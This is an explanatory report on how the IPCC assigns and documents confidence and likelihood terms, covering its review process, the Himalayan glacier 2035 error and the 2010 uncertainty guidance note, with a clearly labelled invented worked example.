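# How the IPCC documents and reviews its judgments of uncertainty, and what AI risk assessments could take from it

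## How the IPCC produces a report and where judgment enters

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses the science of climate change. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, several hundred volunteer scientists read the published literature for it and write down what they think that literature supports. A Reuters report, *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), says these reviews carry weight because hundreds of experts write them and every member government approves them.

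The conclusions in IPCC reports come with labels such as "likely" or "high confidence". A few authors choose each label, and it is unclear how much of their decision an outsider can reconstruct. The IPCC has tried to make this easier by asking authors to explain their reasoning in the text and by publishing reviewers' comments. International AI assessments, which began only recently, have to include judgments of confidence based on much less evidence, and some of their advocates see the IPCC as a model.

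The IPCC divides its subject among three Working Groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, including observed and projected changes in climate. Working Group II covers impacts, vulnerability and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit warming. Each group writes its own report, and a Synthesis Report then combines the three. Producing the full set takes one assessment cycle. The sixth cycle ended in 2023, and the seventh is under way.

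*Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the IPCC works. Jim Skea chairs the IPCC, but the document is a briefing for two workshops and the IPCC has not endorsed it. In IPCC usage, "the Panel" means the governments meeting in plenary session. They elect two co-chairs for each Working Group, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and seven or eight vice-chairs. The co-chairs and vice-chairs form the group's Bureau. A Technical Support Unit gives the Bureau operational, communications and scientific support. The unit has traditionally had 12 to 15 staff, based at the developed-country co-chair's institution and paid for by the host government.

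### Why the literature does not assess itself

Ürge-Vorsatz's *Introduction to IPCC processes* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work that outsiders tend to confuse. A review analyses and summarises a literature. A synthesis integrates it so that people can apply it. She defines an assessment as a synthesis that combines data, models, assumptions and expert judgment to address a complex issue and inform policy.

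The IPCC's estimate of human-caused warming shows why judgment is needed. The summary of the 2021 Working Group I report put the human-caused rise in global surface temperature from 1850–1900 to 2010–2019 at 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. Researchers cannot measure the human share of warming directly, so they infer it by comparing observations with model simulations, and different methods give somewhat different answers. Each study can report an error margin that holds if its method is sound, but it cannot establish how much weight that method deserves relative to other methods, or whether they all share a flaw. Someone has to judge both questions to give a government a single answer.

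"Likely" in that sentence is a *likelihood* term, one of a set the IPCC uses for stated ranges of probability. It means 66 to 100%, so the authors judged the chance that the true value lies between 0.8 and 1.3°C to be at least about two in three. *Confidence* is a separate, qualitative rating of how valid a finding is, in five steps from very low to very high. It is based on two other ratings, one of how good the evidence is and one of how well it agrees. These terms make up the IPCC's *calibrated language*, which authors may use only in senses fixed in advance. A 2010 guidance note sets out the detailed rules.

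A *key finding* is a conclusion that authors put forward for their chapter's summary with such a term attached. For each key finding, the chapter should contain a *traceable account* describing how the authors weighed the evidence and agreement and arrived at the finding and its stated certainty. Skea and colleagues write that "authors make these judgements." The account for the warming estimate would be in the chapter on human influence.

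### From scoping to approval

A report takes three to four years from when governments agree to produce it. It starts with a scoping meeting, for which governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate participants. About 240 people attended the one for the seventh cycle, spread across the three Working Groups. Participants draft an outline of chapter titles, indicative bullet points for each chapter and explanatory notes. The Panel then meets to refine and agree the outline. The formal procedures require both meetings.

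Politics already enters when governments agree the outlines of the reports. They agreed the three outlines for the seventh cycle at Hangzhou, China, in February 2025, and Skea said afterwards that the negotiations "had some of the quality of an approval session", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). An outline determines which questions get a chapter, and therefore a team of authors to answer them, but it contains no findings whose degree of certainty could be disputed yet.

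Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, and the Working Group Bureaux choose among them. Nominees typically outnumber places by five or six to one. A chapter has 10 to 20 authors and a report 10 to 20 chapters; for the seventh cycle the Bureaux selected 664 people across the three groups, a figure that includes the review editors. Their roles differ:

- A *lead author* writes designated sections of a chapter and may enlist contributing authors to prepare technical material. *Coordinating lead authors* answer for the chapter as a whole.
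- A *review editor* sees that the authors consider the comments they receive, and advises on contentious issues. Each chapter has two or three.
- An *expert reviewer* comments on drafts from outside. Reviewers put themselves forward, and the IPCC screens them.

Many chapters also have a chapter scientist, who helps with graphics and checks references. This role grew out of practice and is not mentioned in the formal procedures. Practice also varies between Working Groups and from one cycle to the next, since co-chairs and Technical Support Units have some discretion over how they work. Carbon Brief reports that 59% of the authors chosen for Working Group III in the seventh cycle are new to the IPCC, so most of that group will be choosing confidence levels for an IPCC report for the first time.

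The authors write during and between four lead author meetings, each lasting a week and bringing together perhaps 200 to 250 participants for a single Working Group. The procedures do not require these meetings. The first leads to a *zero-order draft*, a rough text that circulates for internal review and has no formal status.

The authors produce a *first-order draft* after the second meeting, and the procedures require the IPCC to send it to outside experts. In its call for reviewers, the IPCC (2026) invites comments on the accuracy, balance, clarity and comprehensiveness of the text, and asks for full citations of relevant literature. The authors work through these comments at the third meeting, then produce a *second-order draft*. A smaller team writes a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most governments will use. This team usually consists of the coordinating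 lead authors and some lead authors whose contribution seems essential. Experts and governments review the two drafts together, again under the formal procedures.

The fourth meeting leads to the *final government draft* of the report and the final draft of the summary. Governments comment on the summary again, and the drafting team revises it. The Panel must then meet to approve the summary line by line, which in practice means negotiating it, and to accept the long report underneath it in a single decision. Authors may afterwards make slight changes to the chapters to match the approved summary, a step that IPCC insiders call "trickle-back".

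From the first-order draft onwards, authors must answer every comment, either accepting it or explaining why they did not. The IPCC publishes the outside comments and the replies once governments have accepted the report. The Norwegian Environment Agency's *Gi innspill til FNs klimapanel sin andre delrapport* (2026) counts 206,478 comments in the sixth cycle. This record is unusually open, but it begins only after the authors have met twice and produced a complete rough draft, when much of the chapter's shape may already be settled.

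### The seventh cycle in December 2026

All three reports of the current cycle are at the first-order draft stage. The cycle formally began in July 2023, and the authors first met in Paris in December 2025, as the IPCC (2025) had scheduled. It was the first time the three working groups had held a joint meeting of authors. Expert review of the Working Group I draft ran from 10 August to 2 October 2026. USAA-IPCC's *Engage*, a page for American participants, lists closing dates of 4 December for the Working Group II review and 2 February 2027 for the Working Group III review.

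The authors have no agreed end date. At six successive in-person sessions, from Istanbul in January 2024 to Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed to settle when the three reports should appear. They had agreed the workplans for the fifth and sixth cycles with little difficulty. This time the dispute is about the second "global stocktake", a formal appraisal of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to conclude in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes one broad group of countries that wants all three reports out in time for it and another that wants at least one to follow later, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of delay.

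The Addis Ababa session narrowed the choice to four timetables. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists them. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028. Two would complete the set of reports by that autumn, and the other two would delay the mitigation report until February or July 2029.

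A resumed online session ended early on 4 December 2026 with a budget for 2027, which La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* puts at about 10 million Swiss francs. The Panel deferred the timetable to its next in-person session, in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC's press release presented this outcome as allowing all planned work to continue. Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, told *Le Figaro* that the release was "optimistic" and even "misleading", since the work would go on "under very difficult conditions"; Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) relays his remarks. The Panel is also due to consider a special report on cities in Singapore, which Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) identifies as the first report of the cycle. The Synthesis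 Report should follow by late 2029.

The political dispute over the schedule could affect the content of the assessment. Countries that want more time say that researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish soon enough for inclusion, or to get leave for unpaid IPCC work. If they are right, a faster schedule changes which studies are assessed and who assesses them. These difficulties may not fully explain the opposition, though. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the 2025 Lima session for the Quaker UN Office, told Carbon Brief that the blocking governments had serious and genuine concerns, but that small-island states and many of the least developed countries, which have even less capacity, had not raised the same worries about time for review.

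### Where a judgment can go unseen

Authors first choose the literature, and this choice may be the hardest to check from outside. Skea and colleagues put the references in the sixth cycle at about 60,000, with 14,000 each for Working Groups I and III and up to 32,000 for Working Group II. These numbers are rough, and the counts Ürge-Vorsatz gave at the same workshops add up to more than 66,000 papers. On either count, Working Group II had well over a hundred references for each of its 270 authors. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work where it exists. The overwhelming majority of what they cite is in English, and a source in any other language needs an English summary or abstract. Readers can see from the reference list what the authors used, but not what they read and set aside, or never found. Expert review can repair an omission if someone who knows the missing paper registers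 and sends it in.

Then the authors have to weigh one line of evidence against another. Suppose two methods of estimating warming yield overlapping but different ranges. The authors might average them, take the widest span that covers both, or lean on the method they trust more, and each choice gives a different result from the same papers. In a good traceable account, the authors would explain which choice they made and why. A poor account can cite every study and state the conclusion without that explanation, and a casual reader will see little difference because both accounts are dense with citations.

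The choice of term also leaves room for judgment. Roughly the same evidence can support a narrow range with a weak likelihood word or a wider range with a stronger one. Confidence is defined even more loosely. Skea and colleagues reproduce the IPCC's diagram for it, a grid with evidence on one axis and agreement on the other, where darker shading towards the top right-hand corner shows increasing confidence. The grid has no numerical thresholds, and it is hard to see what they would be. Two competent teams could therefore assess every paper in a field the same way and still choose different confidence levels, one "medium" and the other "high".

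Finally, judgment enters in the wording of the summary. Each Working Group report in the sixth cycle ran to between 2,000 and 3,000 pages, and a small team had to decide which findings to carry forward, which to merge and which qualifications to drop. A finding may keep its confidence term but lose the condition that made the term appropriate. Governments then negotiate the sentences in a session closed to the public, though the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service, publishes accounts from inside. Once authors have adjusted a chapter to fit the approved summary, a step called trickle-back, the two documents agree, and a reader who wants to know which one changed has to check the draft that governments received before the meeting.

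## The Himalayan glacier error and the inquiry that followed

In 2007 the IPCC's Working Group II wrongly reported that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably be gone by 2035. The claim appeared in a short case study in the chapter on Asia and went uncorrected for almost three years. The IPCC had kept the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders could later trace much of what had happened. The error also led to an outside inquiry, which prompted many of the IPCC's present rules.

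### The sentence and its sources

According to the IPCC (2007), glaciers in the Himalaya were receding faster than anywhere else, and at the current rate of warming the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". The IPCC then wrote that their total area "will likely shrink" from 500,000 to 100,000 km² by the same year. It cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF.

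A careful reader could have seen that something was wrong without knowing any glaciology. The passage projected that the glaciers would disappear by 2035 and also that they would still cover 100,000 km² that year. It gave their present area as 500,000 km², about seventeen times the three million hectares (30,000 km²) given one paragraph earlier. It also claimed that Himalayan glaciers were retreating faster than any others, but the table it cited listed only Himalayan glaciers.

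The wording also departed from the IPCC's calibrated language. The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* defined "very likely" as a probability of 90 to 99%, and "very high confidence" as at least nine chances in ten of being correct. A likelihood that "is very high" belongs to neither scale, but journalists took it for a defined term. The *New York Times* misquoted the phrase as "very likely", and the *Sunday Times* said the IPCC defined it as a probability above 90%.

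Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, noticed both newspaper errors while tracing the source of the passage. They found nearly the same two sentences in an article that Mridula Chettri wrote for the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* in April 1999. Chettri attributed the first sentence to a study by the International Commission for Snow and Ice. The glaciologist Syed Hasnain wrote that study, which remained unpublished and contains nothing like the quotation. She took the second from a paper by another glaciologist, V. M. Kotlyakov, but he was writing about all the glaciers outside the polar regions, and his date was 2350. The 2035 in the second sentence was therefore a copying error of 315 years. The 2035 in the first has no known source in the scientific literature, and Hasnain has disclaimed it.

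WWF had relied on a different article, from *New Scientist* in June 1999, in which, The Hindu recounts, Hasnain said the glaciers would vanish within 40 years. According to an opinion piece on Countercurrents, WWF later admitted that it had wrongly credited the 2035 prediction to the commission's study. But the IPCC probably did not take its text from WWF, since the figure of 500,000 km² is not in the WWF report. Banerjee and Collins's best evidence is an arithmetic error. The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year. Chettri's table gives 135 metres a year, which is 2,840 divided by 21. The IPCC also printed 135, while WWF had the right figure.

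Better science was available at the time. Hewitt had reported in 2005 that glaciers in the central Karakoram, at the western end of the region, were expanding, and Working Group I was preparing its own detailed survey of glaciers worldwide. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and a lead author in that group, says he alerted the IPCC to the faulty paragraph in 2006, before the report was published.

### What reviewers asked, and what the authors did

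*Climate change assessments* (2010), the report of the InterAcademy Council's later inquiry, says that six experts reviewed the glacier section in the first draft, none of them critically. The IPCC's *Asia* (2006) gives 21 July 2006 as the deadline for comments on the second draft. The section received twelve comments from experts and four from governments on that draft. The table combines the InterAcademy Council's extracts with Banerjee and Collins's comparison of the replies and the final text.

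| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben Gurion University | "100,000? You just said it will disappear." | "Missed to clarify this one" | The contradiction remained |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some western glaciers may be expanding; gave references | "Was unable to get hold of the suggested references" | The section did not cite them |
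| Clair Hanson, IPCC Technical Support Unit | Only one reference in the whole section | "More references added" | Two more appeared, including WWF |
| An expert reviewer | The table has no glaciers outside the Himalaya for comparison | "Revised the section" | No change |
| Government of Japan | Questioned the probability, in two comments | "appropriate revisions and edits made" | The word "likely" appeared in the second sentence; "very high" stayed in the first |
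| Government of India, on the draft summary | A "very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should go | Boxes removed and statements shortened | The claim left the summary but stayed in the chapter |

The authors indicated in eight of their replies that they had revised the passage. Banerjee and Collins found that the text had not changed in five of those cases, so anyone relying on the replies alone would have greatly overestimated how much the section had been revised.

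Japan had asked whether a probability was justified, and the authors responded by adding another one, "likely", which then meant a probability of 66 to 90%, with no more evidence behind it. Hanson's comment may have done more damage. The scientists who run the blog RealClimate (2010) looked through the first and second drafts and found the WWF reference in neither. Banerjee and Collins suggest, as speculation, that an author looking for a source to satisfy Hanson came across the WWF report, saw that it covered similar ground and added it. If so, the review made a baseless claim look better supported. Outside experts had no further formal round in which to question the citation.

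The chapter's review editors should have prevented this. The 1999 procedures required them to ensure that authors considered the review comments and that the text reflected genuine controversies. The InterAcademy Council concluded that the Asia chapter's editors had failed at both tasks, and cited Fowler's comment. The editors did have a lot to read, since the chapter drew 1,553 comments over the two drafts.

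The review system also accepted answers with very little detail. One reviewer of the first draft objected that much of the chapter did not belong in a regional assessment and that its executive summary lacked the necessary content. The reply in the IPCC's *Expert Review of First Order Draft* (2005) was that comments "are considered appropriately" in the second draft. The instructions on a comment form in the IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006) allowed a tick or the word "Addressed" as a reply to minor points. Once the review editors were satisfied, the completed form became "part of the traceable account" of the assessment.

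The review editors' reports could be just as brief. Murdiyarso (2008), in *Statement by Review Editor*, signed off the Technical Summary of the same Working Group II report on a form of printed statements, each followed by "YES/NO". He answered yes to the statements that the authors had properly followed the review process and that the final draft confirmed this. An outsider can tell from such answers that the editor was satisfied, but not what he had looked at.

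### The correction and the inquiry

By 18 January 2010, the press had traced the claim to WWF and *New Scientist*, and the IPCC had promised to investigate (Hood, 2010). On 20 January, the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and Working Group co-chairs issued a statement. They reaffirmed the IPCC's broader conclusion about widespread loss of glacier mass, according to a summary by IISD (2010), a sustainable development institute. The InterAcademy Council later criticised this response as slow and evasive. It came more than a month after the error had become widely known, and the IPCC's leaders did not say whether there had been an error or whether they would correct it. The IPCC did acknowledge that the chapter team had skipped the required steps for using non-peer-reviewed literature. Its online version of the chapter still contains the 2035 sentence, under a notice marked "Errata".

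The error was more damaging because hackers had recently released emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and elsewhere, and polls in Britain and the United States showed falling confidence in climate science. On 10 March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The UN Environment Programme gave the council a $950,000 contract.

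The Council appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. They had about four months. The committee met three times, heard from IPCC officials and critics, held meetings with experts in Brazil, China and the United States, and posted a public questionnaire. More than 400 people contributed. Twelve outside experts then reviewed the draft, and the Council completed the report on 30 August.

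The committee's terms of reference, which the IPCC (2010) circulated to governments, directed it to review procedures such as data quality control, the use of non-peer-reviewed literature, and expert and government review. It did not re-examine climate science. The committee judged the assessment process successful overall but in need of substantial reform. On the glacier passage, it blamed the authors for not considering thoughtful comments or properly evaluating their source, and the review editors for letting this happen.

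### High confidence in vague statements

The InterAcademy Council's criticism of uncertainty language extended well beyond the glacier error. Each of the three Working Groups had used a different scale. Working Group I mostly gave likelihoods, and Working Group III only described how much evidence there was and how well experts agreed. Working Group II mostly used a confidence scale that, unlike today's, was numerical, with "high confidence" meaning about eight chances in ten of being correct. The committee doubted that anyone needed numerical scales for both confidence and likelihood. It observed that one could have very high confidence that throwing two sixes is extremely unlikely, but it would be simpler to call the throw extremely unlikely.

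Working Group II's summary contained 71 conclusions about future impacts, many without a date or a stated amount of warming. One, which carried "very high confidence", was that nearly all European regions would be "negatively affected by some future impacts of climate change". It is hard to imagine a future in which that would be false. The committee thought the statement might well be true but that authors should not have assigned it a probability. If authors can raise their confidence in a claim by making it less specific, a high rating may reflect only the claim's vagueness.

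The committee also found high confidence where there was little evidence. The summary warned, again with high confidence, that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020", but the support for this was a small number of unpublished studies. The sentence could also be criticized as vague, because "up to" covers any loss from zero to half. The committee noted that one could argue this wording made the conclusion certain to be true. Policymakers would more naturally have read it as a forecast of severe losses.

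The guidance in force since 2005 had warned authors against "trivializing statements just to increase their confidence" and asked them for a traceable account of how they reached their ratings. But the committee could not tell from the finished reports whose judgments the ratings represented or how the authors had reached them.

### What the Council recommended and the Panel adopted

The recommendations that bear on certainty and review were these:

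- Lead authors should give a traceable account of how they arrived at their ratings, and document that they had considered a range of scientific views.
- Authors should use numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and indicate whether a probability came from measurement, models or expert judgment. They should not attach confidence ratings to ill-defined outcomes.
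- Where practical, authors should use formal expert elicitation for key results. Informal discussion aimed at consensus tends to give too little weight to extreme outcomes.
- The IPCC should encourage review editors to use their full authority. They should write a summary of the most significant issues that reviewers raised, which authors would have to answer in detail. Other substantive comments would need a short reply and editorial ones none.
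- The IPCC should tighten and enforce its rules on literature that was not peer-reviewed, and specify which kinds were unacceptable.

Governments considered the report at Busan, South Korea, in October 2010. They put some recommendations into effect at once and gave others to task groups (IPCC, 2026). In May 2011, at Abu Dhabi, they created an Executive Committee to act between plenary sessions, as the Council had proposed. That November, at Kampala, they adopted revised procedures for preparing and reviewing reports, along with rules for implementing a conflict-of-interest policy. They adopted a communications strategy at Geneva in June 2012. The recommendations on traceable accounts and probabilities concerned the IPCC's uncertainty guidance, which it replaced with a new note in 2010.

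The Panel did not adopt all of the Council's suggestions. The Council wanted authors to spend less time on trivial comments, but authors must still answer every one. The reforms also did not settle who should choose the review editors. The Council had pointed out that the co-chairs who oversee a report also select its review editors, so the review is not truly independent. It offered alternatives but did not formally recommend any. In 2026, members of the IPCC's Bureau were still discussing selection criteria for review editors, including what to do about editors from the same institutions as the authors.

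The Panel also adopted a protocol for handling possible errors in published reports. The IPCC had no such procedure in January 2010. The protocol is now an annex to the procedures for IPCC reports and includes deadlines, which the Panel amended in 2013. It can speed up a correction once someone notices a mistake, but noticing the glacier error took almost three years.

### Whether the rules or the authors failed

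In its 2010 acknowledgement, the IPCC implied that the rules were sound and the authors had not followed them. The InterAcademy Council largely agreed, and called the procedures for unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources adequate. The procedures support this view. Authors had to assess such a source critically and send the co-chairs a copy if it was unpublished, and the chapter team had to review its quality and validity before using it. If the team had checked the passage against the WWF report, it would have found that the figure of 500,000 km² was not in it.

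Only the authors were obliged to check the sources, and nobody else was in a good position to know whether they had. The co-chairs had to collect and index unpublished sources, which they could do without reading them. Review editors had to see that authors selected and used sources "in a consistent manner", which is a weaker test than whether a source supports a sentence. Reviewers could ask for copies of unpublished material, but the WWF citation was added too late for them to request that source. The authors did not have to record what their critical assessment had involved, so a chapter could look the same whether they had done it carefully or not at all.

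The committee's evidence suggests that the problem went beyond one careless team. Authors were supposed to flag unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources in the reference lists. The committee searched all three Working Group reports and found few such flags, although only 59% of Working Group II's references in the previous assessment had been peer-reviewed journal articles. If so many authors could ignore the rule without review editors or co-chairs stopping them, it needed enforcement, and encouraging review editors to use their authority seems a rather mild remedy.

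The uncertainty guidance had a similar weakness. It reserved the numerical scales for findings with high agreement and much evidence, but it also let authors use them whenever they thought it appropriate. It required traceable accounts only for key findings. The glacier claim was going to be in the summary until after India objected. Once the authors dropped it from the summary, it was arguably no longer a key finding, and they could leave it in the chapter without explaining it. The comment files show what reviewers asked about the date and how the authors deflected their questions, but not why the authors believed the date. Banerjee and Collins had to trace its probable source by matching a mistake in long division.

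## The 2010 guidance note on confidence, likelihood and traceable accounts

The IPCC had begun to revise its uncertainty guidance before the InterAcademy Council completed its inquiry. On 6 and 7 July 2010, about eight weeks before the Council's report came out, the co-chairs of the three Working Groups held a small meeting at Jasper Ridge in Stanford, California. The IPCC (2010) told governments afterwards that the distinction between its scales had not been completely clear. The Working Groups had sometimes used the scales inconsistently, which had confused readers of the 2007 reports.

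Thirteen scientists, including a co-chair from each Working Group, finished new guidance in November 2010. The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how an author team should get from a body of literature to a finding with a stated degree of certainty. They wrote it for the assessment that ended in 2014, but it stayed in use. In *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of later IPCC reports, Janzwood observed that the framework had not changed since 2010.

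The note has less authority than the IPCC's procedures. According to its cover, it did not go through formal IPCC review, and the Panel "urged" its implementation. The IPCC (2026) classes such notes as supporting material, meant to "guide and assist" authors. The procedures require authors to answer every review comment, but authors have no similar obligation to follow the note. Five of its eleven numbered paragraphs open with advice to "consider" something or "be aware" of it.

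### Before the team rates anything

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask chapter teams to identify where they may need to describe a range of views and where they will need a single collective view. They also ask teams to agree on a moderated and balanced process for reaching that view before any particular dispute comes up. This is sensible because, once everyone knows who holds which opinion, any choice of procedure will favour somebody.

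Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stick too closely to earlier ones, such as the range in the previous report. As "one possible way" to avoid this, they suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts. Suppose a senior scientist speaks first and puts a probability at 80%. A colleague who would have written 50% may now say 70%, and the team ends up with a narrower range than its members believe. The IPCC had also warned about convergence in its 2005 guidance, but had not suggested this remedy.

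According to the guidance note, experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which is the possibility that their models or concepts are wrong or incomplete. Authors should report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, since risk depends on both probability and consequence. A 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so authors might give both figures. If the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact without a qualifier, as Working Group I did in 2013 when it called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

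### Rating evidence and agreement

For each key finding, the team then rates the *evidence* as limited, medium or robust and the *agreement* as low, medium or high. The evidence rating depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. "Type" covers theory, data, models, an understanding of mechanisms, and expert judgment. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work support the same conclusion.

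The note does not define agreement. Its writers meant agreement across the scientific community, not just within the author team, and they distinguished it from consistency. Ten studies that share one weak method may give consistent results while specialists still dispute what those results show. Consistency already counts towards the evidence rating, so a team that confuses it with agreement will count consistency twice.

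The two ratings form a grid of nine cells. The table shows what authors should attach to a finding in each cell.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or a probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No instruction | No instruction | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
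| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No instruction | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

In the three cells marked "no instruction", neither rating is at the top of its scale and at least one is medium. These cases are not unusual, so it is odd that the note has no rule for them. Its writers later advised authors to assign confidence in these cases whenever they could.

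Confidence combines the ratings for evidence and agreement in one term. It rises with better evidence and more agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues deliberately left the relationship flexible, so IPCC authors may assign different confidence levels to findings with the same two ratings. Under the guidance, IPCC authors should not treat confidence as a probability. They should present findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only for areas of major concern, and carefully explain why they are presenting them. A summary full of "medium" and "high" ratings may therefore be partly the result of authors leaving out weaker findings.

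### Likelihood and the six criteria

Authors who can put a probability on a finding may use the likelihood scale. The terms marked with an asterisk are additional terms that authors used a few times in the 2007 reports and may use again where appropriate.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
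| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is "likely" as well as "extremely likely". Their boundaries are also "fuzzy", so a finding with an estimated probability of 65% can still be called "likely". The probability may come from statistics, models or the views of experts. If authors know enough to give an exact range, such as 90 to 95%, or a full distribution, they should give that instead of a word. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

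Mastrandrea and colleagues then list six situations, A to F, according to how much authors know about the quantity in question.

| | What the authors know | What they should report | What they should explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or not measurable | Evidence and agreement only | The governing factors, and what could push the quantity up or down |
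| B | Its direction, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement | The basis for the confidence rating, and how far they would expect an opposite change |
| C | Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement | The basis for the estimate, and the assumptions; confidence in any assumption that matters a great deal |
| D | A range | Likelihood or another probability if possible, otherwise confidence | What sets the outer bounds, the assumptions and the role of structural uncertainty |
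| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | Likelihood, with confidence that should be high or very high | The assumptions and the role of structural uncertainty |
| F | One or more full probability distributions | A graph or percentiles, with confidence that should be high or very high | The method, the assumptions and the role of structural uncertainty |

Authors should choose the most informative form that the evidence supports. The evidence on how farmers adapt to drought may never support more than B, and it would be a mistake to invent a probability to make that chapter look as rigorous as the ones on physics.

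### What a traceable account has to contain

Mastrandrea and colleagues define a traceable account as a description, in the chapter text, of how the chapter's authors evaluated the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement, which together form the basis for a key finding. Every key finding needs a traceable account, including findings that carry a likelihood term.

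The note lists four other things that the account "may include": the standards of evidence applied, how authors combined or reconciled different lines of evidence, any conditional assumptions, and an explanation of critical factors. The second item is therefore optional, yet outsiders often need it most, because the way authors reconcile their evidence can determine the published number. Criteria D to F partly make up for this, since authors should explain the outer bounds of any range they give and the method behind any distribution.

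The definition of a traceable account became narrower in 2010. In its guidance for the previous assessment, the IPCC (2005) had asked for an account of "the steps used to arrive at estimates of uncertainty or confidence". The 2010 definition covers the evaluation of evidence and agreement, but not the step from those ratings to a confidence level. The grid allows more than one confidence level for the same pair of ratings, so an author team has to choose. The team could satisfy the definition by explaining why it rated evidence medium and agreement high, without explaining why it then chose "high confidence" rather than "medium".

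The note also has no template for an account, no minimum length, no worked example and no penalty for leaving the account out. It does not instruct authors to keep the individual assessments they wrote down before the discussion, to publish how many of them favoured each term, or to record which terms they considered and rejected. Mastrandrea and colleagues give review editors an important role in ensuring that authors use calibrated language consistently, but do not ask them to certify that each finding has an account. The note's writers did expect every key finding in a chapter's executive summary to refer to the section containing its account, so a reader can at least check whether one exists.

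Asking authors for more would have drawbacks. They are volunteers with thousands of papers to read, and filling in a form for every finding would leave less time for reading. Some might also be less frank if they knew their individual estimates would become public. But teams could publish the spread of estimates without names, which would take little extra work once members had written their estimates down.

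### An invented example

Suppose a chapter team is assessing how much less water a mountain river will carry each year by 2050, under one scenario for future emissions. The literature consists of three studies, all invented here:

- Ahmed's team ran a model of the river using rainfall from twenty climate models. It found a fall in flow of 10 to 30%, which it gave as a 90% range.
- Brandt's team used a different model of the river but the same rainfall projections. It found a fall of 5 to 25%, again as a 90% range.
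- Costa's team extrapolated from forty years of measurements and found a fall of 0 to 20%.

The authors rate the evidence as medium. It includes both models and observations, and the three ranges overlap. But there are only three studies, and Ahmed and Brandt would both be wrong if the rainfall projections were wrong. Forty years is also a short record for a river whose flow varies naturally from decade to decade. Agreement is high that the flow will fall, since none of the studies projects an increase, but only medium on how far it will fall.

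If the authors can identify only the direction of change, criterion B applies. With medium evidence and high agreement, they write that the river's annual flow will decrease by 2050 (*high confidence*).

Criterion D applies to the size of the fall. The authors propose a range of 5 to 30%, which covers everything from Ahmed and Brandt and most of Costa's range. Before discussing it, each of the five authors writes down the probability that the true figure will lie within it. They write 60, 70, 70, 75 and 95%. The author who wrote 95% had accepted the two modelling studies without noticing that they shared rainfall projections, and she lowers her estimate to 75%. The author who wrote 60% keeps that estimate. The team concludes that by 2050 the river's annual flow will *likely* be 5 to 30% lower than today (*medium confidence*).

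In a good traceable account, the team would explain why the evidence is only medium. They would also state that the upper bound comes from Ahmed and the lower from Brandt, that they gave Costa's result less weight because of the short record, and that they chose "likely" instead of "very likely" because the two models shared their rainfall data. A reader who thought this too cautious, or not cautious enough, would know where to object. But the authors could leave out the 60% estimate without breaking any rule, and readers would then not learn that one author in five had put the probability below the threshold for "likely".

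### From odds to words

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty in 2000, for its third assessment. They offered all three Working Groups a common process and a set of defined terms. They already saw the difficulty that the river team ran into, and asked "how can individual subjective judgments be aggregated into group positions?" (reproduced in Moss 2011, *Reducing Doubt About Uncertainty*). The Working Groups still used the terms differently from one another, and the IPCC issued a revised version after a workshop in 2004.

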